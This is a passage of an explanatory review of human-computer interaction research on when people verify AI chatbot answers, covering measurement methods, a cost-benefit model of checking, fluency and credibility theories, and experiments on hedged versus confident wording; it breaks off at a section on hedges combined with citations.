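# What makes people check an AI answer: the effects of stakes, surprise, hedging, fluency, length and citations

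## What counts as checking and how it is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and search engines that write their own summaries, answer questions with text from a large language model, a program that composes sentences from patterns in its training data. Some of that text is false. Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a *hallucination*. Hallucinations tend to read just like correct answers, so people must do something extra to tell them apart, and nobody has time to do that for every claim. Whether people check an answer may depend on the question (its stakes, its difficulty, whether the answer is a surprise) or on the answer itself (doubtful or confident wording, length, polish, citations, a warning). Researchers, most of them in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, have tried to work out which of these factors matter and whether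 the answers people check are the ones that are wrong.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives an example of the choices open to a user. An assistant tells her, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." If the answer links to the notice, she can open it. If it doesn't, she can search for the agency's website or call the office. She can also ask the assistant "Are you sure?" or object that the notice gives Monday as the deadline. Or she can do none of these and write Friday in her calendar.

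*Checking* means any step a user takes to find out whether an AI answer is right before using it. Opening the notice, searching the web and telephoning the office are *external checking*, because the evidence comes from outside the answer. Asking "Are you sure?" is *checking in the chat*, where the user asks the same assistant for evidence or confirmation. This takes only a few keystrokes, but it gives weaker evidence because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. *Challenging* means telling the assistant that it is wrong or offering a correction, such as by replying that the notice gives Monday. A challenge may be based on a check the user has already made elsewhere or on a hunch.

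Other terms describe the outcome, regardless of how the user reached it. *Agreement* means that her final answer matches the AI's. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting one that is right. If applications close on Wednesday and the user accepts the AI's answer of Friday, she has overrelied. If Friday is correct and she rejects it, she has underrelied. *Trust*, by contrast, is a state of mind. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of others, whereas reliance is something a person does.

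### Why agreement and trust are poor stand-ins

Many experiments record agreement, partly because it is easy to do. But agreement doesn't distinguish a user who opens the notice, confirms that it gives Friday and accepts the answer from one who accepts it without looking. A user may also reject Friday because it sounds wrong to her, without checking anything.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the experimental literature, distinguishes between users doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it. Of the 18 studies in its table, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine doubt. In most of this literature, a claim that some feature "makes people more careful" is therefore an inference from their final answers.

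An experiment on medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows how shaky that inference can be. A group that never saw any AI answers still gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time, because the questions had only two possible answers and the AI was sometimes right. People who saw the AI's answers agreed with them 81% of the time. Only the gap between the two figures can reflect the AI's influence, and even the gap does not show whether anyone looked anything up.

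Agreement and checking can also change independently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared four groups who saw the same medical answers with different displays of the model's confidence. People who saw individual words shaded according to the model's uncertainty agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no confidence display (73% against 67%), but they did not click or search significantly less. People who saw a separate score for each step of the reasoning agreed 67% of the time, the same as the baseline, but they clicked a link on only 32% of answers, compared with 56% at baseline. An experimenter who measured only agreement would have flagged the shaded words as a concern and missed the drop in checking with the step-by-step scores.

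Trust is also a poor substitute for measuring checking. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the relation between trust and reliance is not linear, since people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A user who has little trust in chatbots may still accept a chatbot's answer that the deadline is Friday, because it is eleven at night and the office that could confirm it is closed.

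### The usual experiment

Most of the controlled studies follow a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor paradigm, with the participant as judge and the AI as advisor. The participant reads a question, sees an AI answer, may be able to consult links or search the web, and then submits a final answer, usually with a confidence rating. After a handful of questions, the participant fills in a questionnaire about the system.

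Researchers usually generate the AI answers beforehand, so that every participant sees the same errors, and then vary a single feature, such as a doubtful opening phrase. In the 2024 medical experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no questions. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could use any other resource they liked. In a later study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, an overlapping team, gave 308 people trivia questions and asked them not to run their own searches, so they could check an answer externally only by clicking a link in it. Such rules matter when comparing checking rates across studies.

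The questions have to be hard, or participants would answer from memory. For the trivia experiment, the researchers tested 32 questions on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Choosing hard questions also meant that the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones, so when the AI gave only a yes or no, participants agreed with it more often when it was wrong (78%) than when it was right (67%). Agreement in this experiment therefore partly reflects what people already believed.

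The design makes the experiments more controlled but less realistic. Half of the answers are wrong because that split makes the comparison efficient, so the figure does not estimate how often chatbots err. Both teams paid a flat fee, so participants lost nothing by getting a medical question wrong. A search box beside the answer may also remind people to use it, as Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge of their interface. Checking rates from such experiments are therefore poor predictors of what people do at home. Differences between groups within one experiment are more reliable, because all the groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

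### What each measure leaves out

Link clicks are the most common direct measure of external checking. They are hard to fake, and software can count them without interrupting anyone. But an average click rate can hide large differences between people. Participants in the trivia experiment opened a source on about 26% of the answers that had one, but 189 of the 308 never opened any, and 45 did so every time. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while speaking their thoughts aloud, and the rate was 64%. An observer in the room can make people more diligent, although using a live chatbot may account for part of the difference.

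A click count also leaves out people who inspect a source without opening it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of how chatbots display their sources, found that ChatGPT users hovered over references, which brings up a small preview, about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Whether a glance at a preview counts as checking is debatable, because it can show the user that the source exists and is on the right subject, but seldom that it supports the claim.

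Logging web searches captures a more independent kind of check, because the user chooses the search words and sees sources that the chatbot did not pick. Villavicencio and colleagues built a Google panel into the page and recorded its use, so a participant who searched on her phone instead would have been counted as not searching. A browser extension that logs every address, such as the one described in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), misses fewer searches. But many people quit the study rather than install it, those who stay can work in a separate window, and the log does not show what they read on a page.

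Time spent is easy to record but hard to interpret. In the trivia experiment, people spent about twice as long on answers where they opened a source (2.1 minutes against 1.1), which fits the idea that people who take longer are checking more carefully. But in the medical experiment, people with AI answers spent longer on each question than people without them (2.1 minutes against 1.6), even though they reported searching the web on far fewer questions (19% against 93%). Reading a long answer takes time, and total time doesn't show how much of it went to checking.

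Follow-up messages are the natural measure of checking in the chat. Experimenters often cannot let participants send them freely, because a live model would make different mistakes with different people. In the trivia experiment, participants could write a follow-up question but received no reply. Kim and colleagues treat the result as partly a proxy for satisfaction, and it counts requests for a source together with requests to learn more about the subject. Logs of real conversations contain genuine follow-ups but, as Biswas and Lin note of the logs they coded, no source clicks or outside browsing. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the logs whether a user who sent no follow-up checked the answer elsewhere.

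The remaining method is to ask people what they did. Self-reports can capture checks that logs cannot, such as a phone call or a question to a colleague, but they tend to overstate checking. In the medical experiment, the software recorded link clicks on 31–35% of answers, depending on the group, while participants said they had based their final answer on their own reading of the links for 64–72%. Some of this gap is probably self-flattery, and some comes from a different idea of what counts as reading. One participant explained that a link's title was good enough if it gave the same answer as the AI. Survey figures need particular caution because there is usually no log to compare them with.

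No single measure of checking is enough, so the more convincing experiments use several. With the step-by-step scores, people clicked less, searched less and reported relying more on the AI's answer. These measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it much harder to attribute the result to a flaw in any one of them.

### Selective checking

*Selective checking* means checking wrong answers more often than right ones. Even a perfect count of checks would not measure it, and a small calculation shows why it matters.

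Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong. Reader A has no sense of which answers are shaky and checks 30% of them, so she makes 30 checks, 6 of them on wrong answers. Reader B checks 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, which is 12 of each. She makes 24 checks, fewer than Reader A, and reaches twice as many wrong answers. If a warning label leads Reader A to check 45% of all answers, she makes 45 checks and reaches 9 wrong answers, still fewer than Reader B.

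| Reader | Right answers checked (of 80) | Wrong answers checked (of 20) | Total checks | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 30% of everything | 24 | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| A with the warning, 45% of everything | 36 | 9 | 45 | 11 |
| B, 60% of wrong and 15% of right | 12 | 12 | 24 | 8 |

The warning raised the total by half and still left Reader A behind. In general, if a share $e$ of $N$ answers is wrong, and a person checks a share $w$ of the wrong answers and a share $r$ of the right ones, she makes

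$$N\,[\,e\,w + (1-e)\,r\,]$$

checks and reaches $N e w$ errors. The rate $r$ appears only in the cost. (Checks on right answers are not pure waste, since they can save a doubtful user from underreliance.) A feature that only raises the total may therefore help less than one that directs the checks. To direct them, it has to go along with error: a phrase of doubt that appears mostly on shaky answers can steer a reader, and the same phrase on every answer cannot.

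People who saw the step-by-step scores searched the web on 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. The baseline group searched on 34% of answers overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong. The scores therefore reduced the total number of searches, but the searches people gave up seem to have been mostly on right answers. The display looks considerably better when judged by which answers people checked than by how many searches they made.

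Yet the people who saw the scores did not end up with more correct answers (65%, against 66% in the baseline group). Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between attempted and successful verification, since a person can check a wrong answer and still miss the error. In the trivia experiment, participants who opened a source for a wrong answer got the question right 37% of the time, against 24% for those who did not. Those who opened a source still got it wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, although the researchers' own review found the sources mostly accurate. If only half of the checks on wrong answers expose the error, Reader B catches 6 of the 20 and Reader A catches 3.

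Reader A's indiscriminate checks also land on errors less often when the chatbot is more accurate. In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, half of those checks land on an error. With 20 wrong answers in 100, one check in five does, and with 5 in 100, one in twenty does.

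## Theories of when people check what they are told

People will check wrong answers more often than right ones only if something makes them doubt the wrong ones more. Psychologists and economists have several theories of what that might be. Most are older than chatbots and come from research on how people treat advice, web pages and their own first guesses. The simplest starts from the fact that checking takes time.

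### Checking as a cost and a benefit

Suppose a user is about to act on an AI answer. Let $p$ be the chance, as she sees it, that the answer is wrong, and $L$ what she loses if she acts on a wrong one. A check costs her $c$ in time and effort and has a chance $d$ of revealing an error if there is one. Without a check she expects to lose $pL$. With a check she pays $c$ and still loses $L$ whenever the check misses the error, so she expects to lose $c + p(1-d)L$. Checking is the better choice when

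$$c + p(1-d)L < pL, \quad \text{or more simply} \quad p \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose a user asks an AI for the deadline for a $200 rebate. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and calling the office would reveal a mistake 80% of the time. The call is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8. It takes five minutes, which costs her $2.50 at $30 an hour, so she calls. If the same answer were written in smoother prose and she put the chance of error at 1%, the call would seem worth only $1.60 and she would skip it. But the true error rate would still be 5%, so skipping the call would leave her $5.50 worse off on average.

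She therefore checks when her doubt $p$ exceeds $c/(dL)$. This threshold is 6.25% with $50 at stake, about 1.6% with $200 and about 0.16% with $2,000, so at high stakes she checks answers that she hardly doubts. For any one question, the stakes and the cost of a search are much the same whether the chatbot's answer is right or wrong, so raising $L$ or lowering $c$ leads her to check more answers of both kinds. Selective checking therefore depends mostly on whether $p$ is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

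Each feature of a question or an answer should work through one or more of these terms.

| Feature | Term it should change | Expected effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | Raises $p$ | More |
| Surprising answer | Raises $p$ | More |
| Fluent wording | Lowers $p$ | Less |
| High stakes | Raises $L$ | More |
| General warning | Raises $p$ on every answer | More, on right and wrong answers alike |
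| Link to a source | Lowers $c$, changes $d$, may lower $p$ | Unclear |
| Explanation | Lowers $c$ if it is easy to check, may lower $p$ | Unclear |
| Difficult question | Raises $c$, may raise $p$ | Unclear |

A link can raise or lower $d$. A link straight to the agency's notice makes an error easy to see, but a page that the chatbot picked because it contains the same mistake will not reveal the error.

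People don't do this calculation before phoning an office. The rule also leaves out the chance that a bad check will lead the user to abandon a right answer, and it assumes that she considers how likely an error is. It is best read as a claim about which way checking should change when one term changes and the others don't.

### The puzzle of AI explanations

Shortly before chatbots became common, researchers applied this kind of reasoning to AI advice to explain a surprising result. In repeated experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations accepted wrong advice at least as often as people who saw only the advice. Many had expected explanations to make errors easier to catch. Some researchers concluded that overreliance was a fixed bias of human thinking.

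Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who overrelied on AI were making a reasonable choice. A person with AI advice can do the task alone, verify the advice, or accept it, and she picks whichever seems to offer the most benefit for her effort. In the earlier experiments, verifying often took as much effort as doing the task. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question, for example, takes about as much effort as reading the passage. An explanation should reduce overreliance only where it makes verifying much easier than doing the task.

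They tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested one. Half of the 340 people in the first study saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Among people who saw only suggestions, overreliance was higher on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10), as expected if harder tasks take more effort to check. Drawing the path made no difference on the easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes (50 by 50). The researchers had expected a reduction on the medium mazes too and did not find one, so the account correctly predicted that explanations would help on harder tasks, but not how hard the tasks had to be. In later studies,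 overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned more money.

These results fit the cost-benefit rule well, with two reservations. The outcome measured was agreement with wrong suggestions, so checking is only inferred. The drawn path was also an unusually good explanation, because anyone who follows it will see where it goes through a wall. It lowered $c$ and kept $d$ high. A written explanation, such as a chatbot's paragraph about tax law, has no equally visible sign of error and may leave both about where they were. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

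### Epistemic vigilance

The cost-benefit rule takes the user's doubt as given. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a paper about human communication, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) offer a theory of where doubt comes from. They argue that because people depend so heavily on what others tell them, they must have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed. They compare these to the way people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but each pays some attention to where the others are going, mostly without noticing, and pays more when someone lurches. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust.

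Part of this vigilance concerns the source, specifically whether the speaker is competent on the topic and means well. Judging that separately for every topic takes effort, so people often fall back on a general impression. A user who thinks a chatbot is usually right would have the same small doubt about a recipe and a court citation, though the risk may differ greatly. Blanchard and colleagues call the alternative category-based scepticism, in which people doubt certain kinds of content, such as numbers, policy terms or citations, because they know these are more error-prone or matter more. None of the studies they reviewed varied the kind of content, so whether users do this is an open question.

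The other part concerns the content. Understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, so a listener can notice a contradiction with almost no extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so the two claims conflict. What you do next depends on how confident you are in each. If you don't trust Lucy much, you ignore her. If you were only guessing about Gil's job, you drop the guess. You have to stop and decide between them only if you are confident of both.

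For chatbots, this theory gives a more exact prediction than "surprise prompts checking". If a chatbot says that applications close on Friday, a user who vaguely thought they closed on Monday will accept the new date, while one who distrusts chatbots will keep believing it is Monday. The user most likely to check is one who was fairly sure of Monday and generally finds the chatbot reliable, because she can't settle the conflict without more evidence. Someone who knows nothing about the subject has no belief for the answer to contradict, so even an absurd error may not surprise her. This is worrying because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

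Other theorists think that people are more credulous than this. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed that people accept whatever they understand and reject it, if at all, only in a second step that takes effort. In his experiments, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw a signal saying whether each was true or false. As he predicted, participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. When other researchers repeated the design with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. In the cost-benefit rule, the Hopi statements had an $L$ of zero. Gilbert's theory implies that distraction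 makes busy users accept false claims of any kind, while the vigilance theory implies that the danger is mostly limited to claims they don't care about.

The vigilance theory also has a weakness when applied to AI. Sperber and colleagues hold that the main danger in human communication is deception, since other people are mistaken no more often than we are. They write that whether vigilance towards honest mistakes is worthwhile depends on its "cost and reliability", which correspond to $c$ and $d$. A chatbot's false statements are mostly failures of competence, and mechanisms that developed to guard against deception may not be good at noticing them.

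### Fluency, and an experiment that did not hold up

People may also judge how likely a statement is to be true by how easy it is to take in, which psychologists call *processing fluency*. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 by showing people true and false statements in either black or yellow ink on white. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) reports that participants judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as chance, but judged the black ones true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to judge it true. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes two possible explanations: people may believe whatever they have heard, as Gilbert's theory holds, or they may find a repeated statement easier to process and take the ease as a sign of truth.

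If this carries over to chatbots, fluent prose lowers $p$ without changing the error rate, as in the rebate example. The effect should be the same for right and wrong answers, since they tend to read alike.

One theory is that hard-to-read text makes people think harder. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. "Ten cents" comes to mind first, but the answer is five. Students who read the problems in a clear font solved 1.90 of the three on average, while those who read them in a faint, awkward font solved 2.45. The researchers proposed that people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought more carefully. The finding became famous, and it suggested that making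 AI answers a little harder to read might reduce overreliance on them.

The result does not replicate. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. Scores averaged 1.43 with the clear font and 1.42 with the awkward one, and only the original study found a significant benefit. Meyer and colleagues traced the whole original difference to one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the awkward font and only 4 of 20 in the clear one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The clear-font group in 2007 had apparently scored unusually low by chance, and with a typical score from that group the experiment would have found no significant benefit.

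Defenders of the effect suggested that a hard-to-read font helps only able people, who can make use of the extra thought. Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students, or among people who later solved all three problems with a hint. People did take slightly longer with the hard-to-read font (53 seconds against 50), but they may just have been reading more slowly. The 2007 paper had also reported that such a font improved performance on logic puzzles. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online register of replications, records that a large replication project in 2018 found no such benefit, with an effect of −0.03 standard deviations against the original 0.64. Yet *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024) still lists the font experiment as evidence that easy text leads to shallower thinking.

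The failure leaves no good reason to expect that an ugly or awkward chatbot answer will make its readers more careful. The claim that smooth answers seem more likely to be true rests on different experiments, so it may still hold. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013) separates the ease of reading a problem from the ease with which an answer comes to mind, and argues that the two affect thinking differently. The second kind of ease may matter more for chatbots. *Instinct vs Reason*, a conference paper, describes a "Feeling of Rightness" that accompanies a first answer and determines how likely a person is to think further. A chatbot's answer arrives complete and takes the user no effort, so it might produce the same feeling, though these experiments concerned people's own answers.

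Fluency could also help people spot errors. In an experiment on health news described in the same 2024 paper, people who saw an infographic, which is easier to take in than a written story, were better at identifying false stories. The paper suggests that easy material frees up attention for judging the content. A clear answer might therefore both seem truer and be easier to check, and theory alone cannot settle which effect is larger.

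### Credibility heuristics

Researchers who study how people judge websites reached similar ideas. According to Biswas and Lin's summary, Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin showed why people use rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, when evaluating a source properly would take too much effort. Instead of investigating who runs a health site, a reader may go by whether it looks professional and whether she has heard of it. Another heuristic they describe is to distrust a site that breaks the reader's expectations, much as a reader might distrust a surprising AI answer.

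*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) links such rules to the technology itself. MAIN stands for modality (roughly, whether a medium uses text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what seems to be the source), interactivity (how far the user can act on the content) and navigability (how the user moves around it). Each can supply a cue that triggers a heuristic. For instance, when the source appears to be a machine, people can assume that the content is objective because no human chose it.

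Cues of this kind affect $p$, and they can do so without the user reading anything closely. Kim and colleagues list several that might apply to AI answers: a fluent explanation, superficial signs of expertise, or the mere presence of an explanation. Biswas and Lin distinguish material support, such as a link that a user can open, from a *verification signifier*, which is wording that suggests evidence without providing any. "According to the agency's official notice" is a signifier. It may make the answer look sound, but it does not make the notice any easier to find. Signifiers should therefore reduce checking, according to both the cost-benefit rule and the heuristics research.

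### Where the predictions conflict

Under the cost-benefit rule, a question's difficulty has two opposing effects on checking. Hard answers take longer to check, so $c$ rises and people should check less. But users may also think the chatbot is likely to get a hard question wrong, which raises $p$ and gives them more reason to check. The vigilance theory predicts that the first effect is usually stronger for beginners, who know too little to be surprised. It allows for more checking by experts, who have firm beliefs that a wrong answer can contradict.

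The theories make different predictions about explanations. The cost-benefit account predicts that an explanation helps when it is easy to check. Sperber and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, because a listener who can follow an argument can judge it without trusting the speaker. But this works best when the listener can assess the premises independently, and a chatbot's premises come from the same system as its conclusion. The heuristics research suggests that explanations will raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, because people respond more to the presence of reasons than to their quality.

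The theories conflict most sharply over citations. Kim and colleagues suggest that people might click the links and catch errors, or might take the links as a sign of credibility and not bother. In the rebate example, the user who reads the smooth answer puts the chance of error at 1% and doesn't spend five minutes on a phone call to check it. If the answer links to the agency's page, which she can read in one minute at a cost of $0.50, the check is still worth $1.60 to her, so she makes it. But if the link also reassures her, so that she puts the chance of error at 0.2%, the check is worth only $0.32 and she skips it. In general, a link that makes checking five times cheaper should lead to more checking unless it also cuts $p \times d$ to less than a fifth of what it was.

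Researchers cannot tell from click counts alone whether people use links to check an answer or treat them as a sign that it is reliable, because an answer without a link has no clicks to compare. Agreement is more informative if researchers record it separately for right and wrong answers. If people use links to check, adding links should reduce agreement with wrong answers, while agreement with right ones holds steady or rises. If people treat links as a sign of reliability, agreement should rise for both. Plain-text references would also help to separate the two effects, because they offer most of the reassurance of a link but save little time in checking.

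Each account may be right about different people. A link could prompt checking by the minority who always opened sources in the trivia experiment and reassure everyone else, so its average effect on agreement might be close to zero.

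## Experiments on hedged and confident wording

The cost-benefit rule predicts that a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" will make readers think an answer is more likely to be wrong, and so make them more likely to check it. In experiments, hedges do make people less willing to accept an answer, but there is little evidence that they make people look anything up.

### The medical experiment

Most of the research on hedging in chatbots builds on a medical experiment that Kim and colleagues published in 2024. One of its eight questions was whether the US approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before approving it for chronic rhinosinusitis, a long-lasting inflammation of the sinuses. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly answered no and gave two dates with links, one of them to a history of the drug's approvals.

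The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group of 104 saw Copilot's answers without hedges. Another 92 people saw a first-person hedge on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and 94 saw a general hedge on half of them, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The other 114 saw no AI answers and heard nothing about an AI. The hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the answer stayed the same. Hedges appeared in both right and wrong answers, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

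| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% † | 78% | 58% † |
| Gave the correct answer | 64% | 73% † | 68% | 74% † |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 † | 3.80 | – |
| Confidence in own final answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Minutes per question | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 † |
| Clicked a link (estimate for a typical person) | 3% | 7% | 4% | – |
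| Said they used their own web search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% † |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 † | 3.36 | – |

† Significantly different from the group that saw no hedges.

First-person hedges lowered agreement by six points and raised accuracy by nine. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by about half as much, and neither change was statistically significant. People's confidence in their final answers hardly varied. Those who saw unhedged AI answers were as confident as those who had searched the web, but they were wrong more often.

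The group without AI did best and took less time. This is partly a result of the design, because half of Copilot's answers were wrong. On the four questions that Copilot got wrong, 65% of the answers from people without AI were correct, against 33% from people who saw its unhedged answers. On the four it got right, the figures were 78% and 89%. If those rates held elsewhere, people would do better with unhedged AI answers than with search alone if fewer than about a quarter of the AI answers were wrong.

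### Whether the hedges led to checking

The groups that saw hedges did not check significantly more than people who saw none. They opened links about as often, and the differences in reported web searches could easily have arisen by chance. The link figures in the table are far below the raw click rates of 31–35% because they describe a typical person, who seldom clicks. In the general-hedge group, 50 of the 94 people never opened a link and 17 opened one on every question.

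A more sensitive test compares the hedged and unhedged answers that the same people saw. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the web on 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, a significant difference. In the general group the figures were 27% and 19%, and the difference was not significant. Link clicks did not rise in either group. They were 10% on hedged answers and 14% on unhedged ones in the first-person group, and 33% and 32% in the general group. The evidence for extra checking is therefore one self-reported measure, and people in this experiment said they had read links about twice as often as they clicked them. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 11 wrote that the hedges had led them to open the links, and 13 wrote that the hedges had led them to search.

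Hedging had a clearer effect on acceptance. People in the general group agreed with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones. They also spent about 23 seconds longer on the hedged ones, though they may have been rereading or hesitating rather than checking.

People gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, which they would not have done if they had switched sides blindly. Otherwise, lower agreement with the AI could have raised accuracy without any checking, because with only two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong "no" is bound to be right. Kim and colleagues made this comparison in an exploratory analysis, one they had not committed to in advance.

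| Share of correct final answers | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| General group | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

In the general group, a hedge led about 23% of people who would have accepted a wrong answer to reject it, and about 12% of people who would have accepted a right answer to reject it. In the first-person group, the figures were about 15% for wrong answers and 3% for right ones. Something must have helped these people tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps a search, a source or a sense that the answer was odd. The experiment covered only eight questions, so these proportions are rough.

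### Why first-person hedges seemed to work better

Kim and colleagues took the distinction between first-person and impersonal hedges from marketing research by Demi Oba and Jonah Berger, who found that hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than "It feels like". In the medical experiment, however, first-person hedges made the AI's answers less persuasive. Kim and colleagues suggest that both results arise because a first-person message engages readers more and so strengthens whatever it conveys, which here was doubt. By the same reasoning, they advise caution with first-person phrases such as "I'm certain", which could strengthen unjustified confidence.

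Participants' comments suggest another explanation. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group cited its own limitations, compared with 7% of the general group. People in the general group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%). A reader who takes "I'm not sure" to mean that this AI doesn't know can expect another source to do better, while one who takes "It's not clear" to mean that the medical evidence is unclear may see little point in searching. About nine in ten people in each group noticed the hedges, so attention doesn't explain the difference.

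The first-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of the AI's unhedged answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the general group and the group that saw no hedges. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system, and one participant in it called the system "very non-committal" and said she could not trust it.

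This helps to explain why the general hedges had no significant effect overall. They lowered agreement with the answers that contained them from 85% to 71%. But people in that group agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often than people who never saw a hedge (85% against 81%), perhaps because an answer without a hedge seemed safe by comparison. The two effects largely cancelled out in the group average. The researchers had also chosen a group size of about 90 to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment was too small to detect a modest one reliably.

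The ranking of first-person and general hedges is less secure than it looks. First-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges and general hedges did not, but the two kinds did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, only in willingness to use the system. Some first-person versions also contained "I would guess", which sounds weaker than the "it seems like" in every general version. If the aim is selective checking, the general wording might be better because it produced a sharper contrast between hedged and unhedged answers, but this would help only if the hedges were on the answers that people should doubt.

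### Confident phrases and plain statements

Chatbots also write phrases that signal certainty, such as "I'm 100% sure it is". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people respond to such phrases. They recruited 135 bilingual people, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them hard geography questions in both English and their other language. Each question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, came with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

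This design isolates the effect of wording because participants never saw the answer. Unlike most reliance experiments, it also includes a direct question about checking. But the choice was hypothetical. Participants could choose to look something up without having to do it, so the figures probably overstate how often they would search in real life.

Participants relied on confident phrases 66% of the time in English, 62% in German, 55% in French and 79% in Japanese. They relied less on the AI when it hedged, as in the medical experiment. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", than on confident phrases. A chatbot that never wrote "definitely" would therefore still lead people to accept wrong answers. In the medical experiment, people likewise accepted about four out of five answers that contained no claim of certainty.

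Japanese was the exception, because the same bilingual people relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English whenever its reply contained any marker of certainty or doubt, including a hedge. Hedges are common in ordinary Japanese, so a Japanese reader may take "I think" as politeness. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, also hedged more in Japanese when the researchers asked it to include such markers. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak, while in English 96% were moderate or strong. This extra hedging did not protect Japanese readers from relying on the AI too much, because they discounted it.

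Rathi and colleagues combined these results with the error rates of confident answers. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase in English on a set of exam questions, it was wrong 11% of the time. Multiplying that by the 66% reliance rate gives a chance of about 7.5% that a confident answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. For Japanese, the figure is 11.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the figures are 25% and 55%. The calculation takes reliance from trivia questions and error rates from exam questions, and it assumes that people can't tell which confident answers are wrong, so it is more useful for comparing languages than for predicting how many errors people accept.

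Expressing some doubt can raise trust in an AI answer. Rathi and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty raised trust. Shading words to show uncertainty also raised agreement in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. People may take some admitted doubt as a sign that the system is careful elsewhere. One participant in the medical experiment thought the AI hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Others thought it was avoiding liability, and neither interpretation gives people much reason to check the answer.

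### Hedges beside citations

Hedges and citations often appear in the same answer, and they may have opposite effects. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park from a November 2025 workshop, tested the combination on quiz questions. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each came with a source that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the source with a button but could not search elsewhere.

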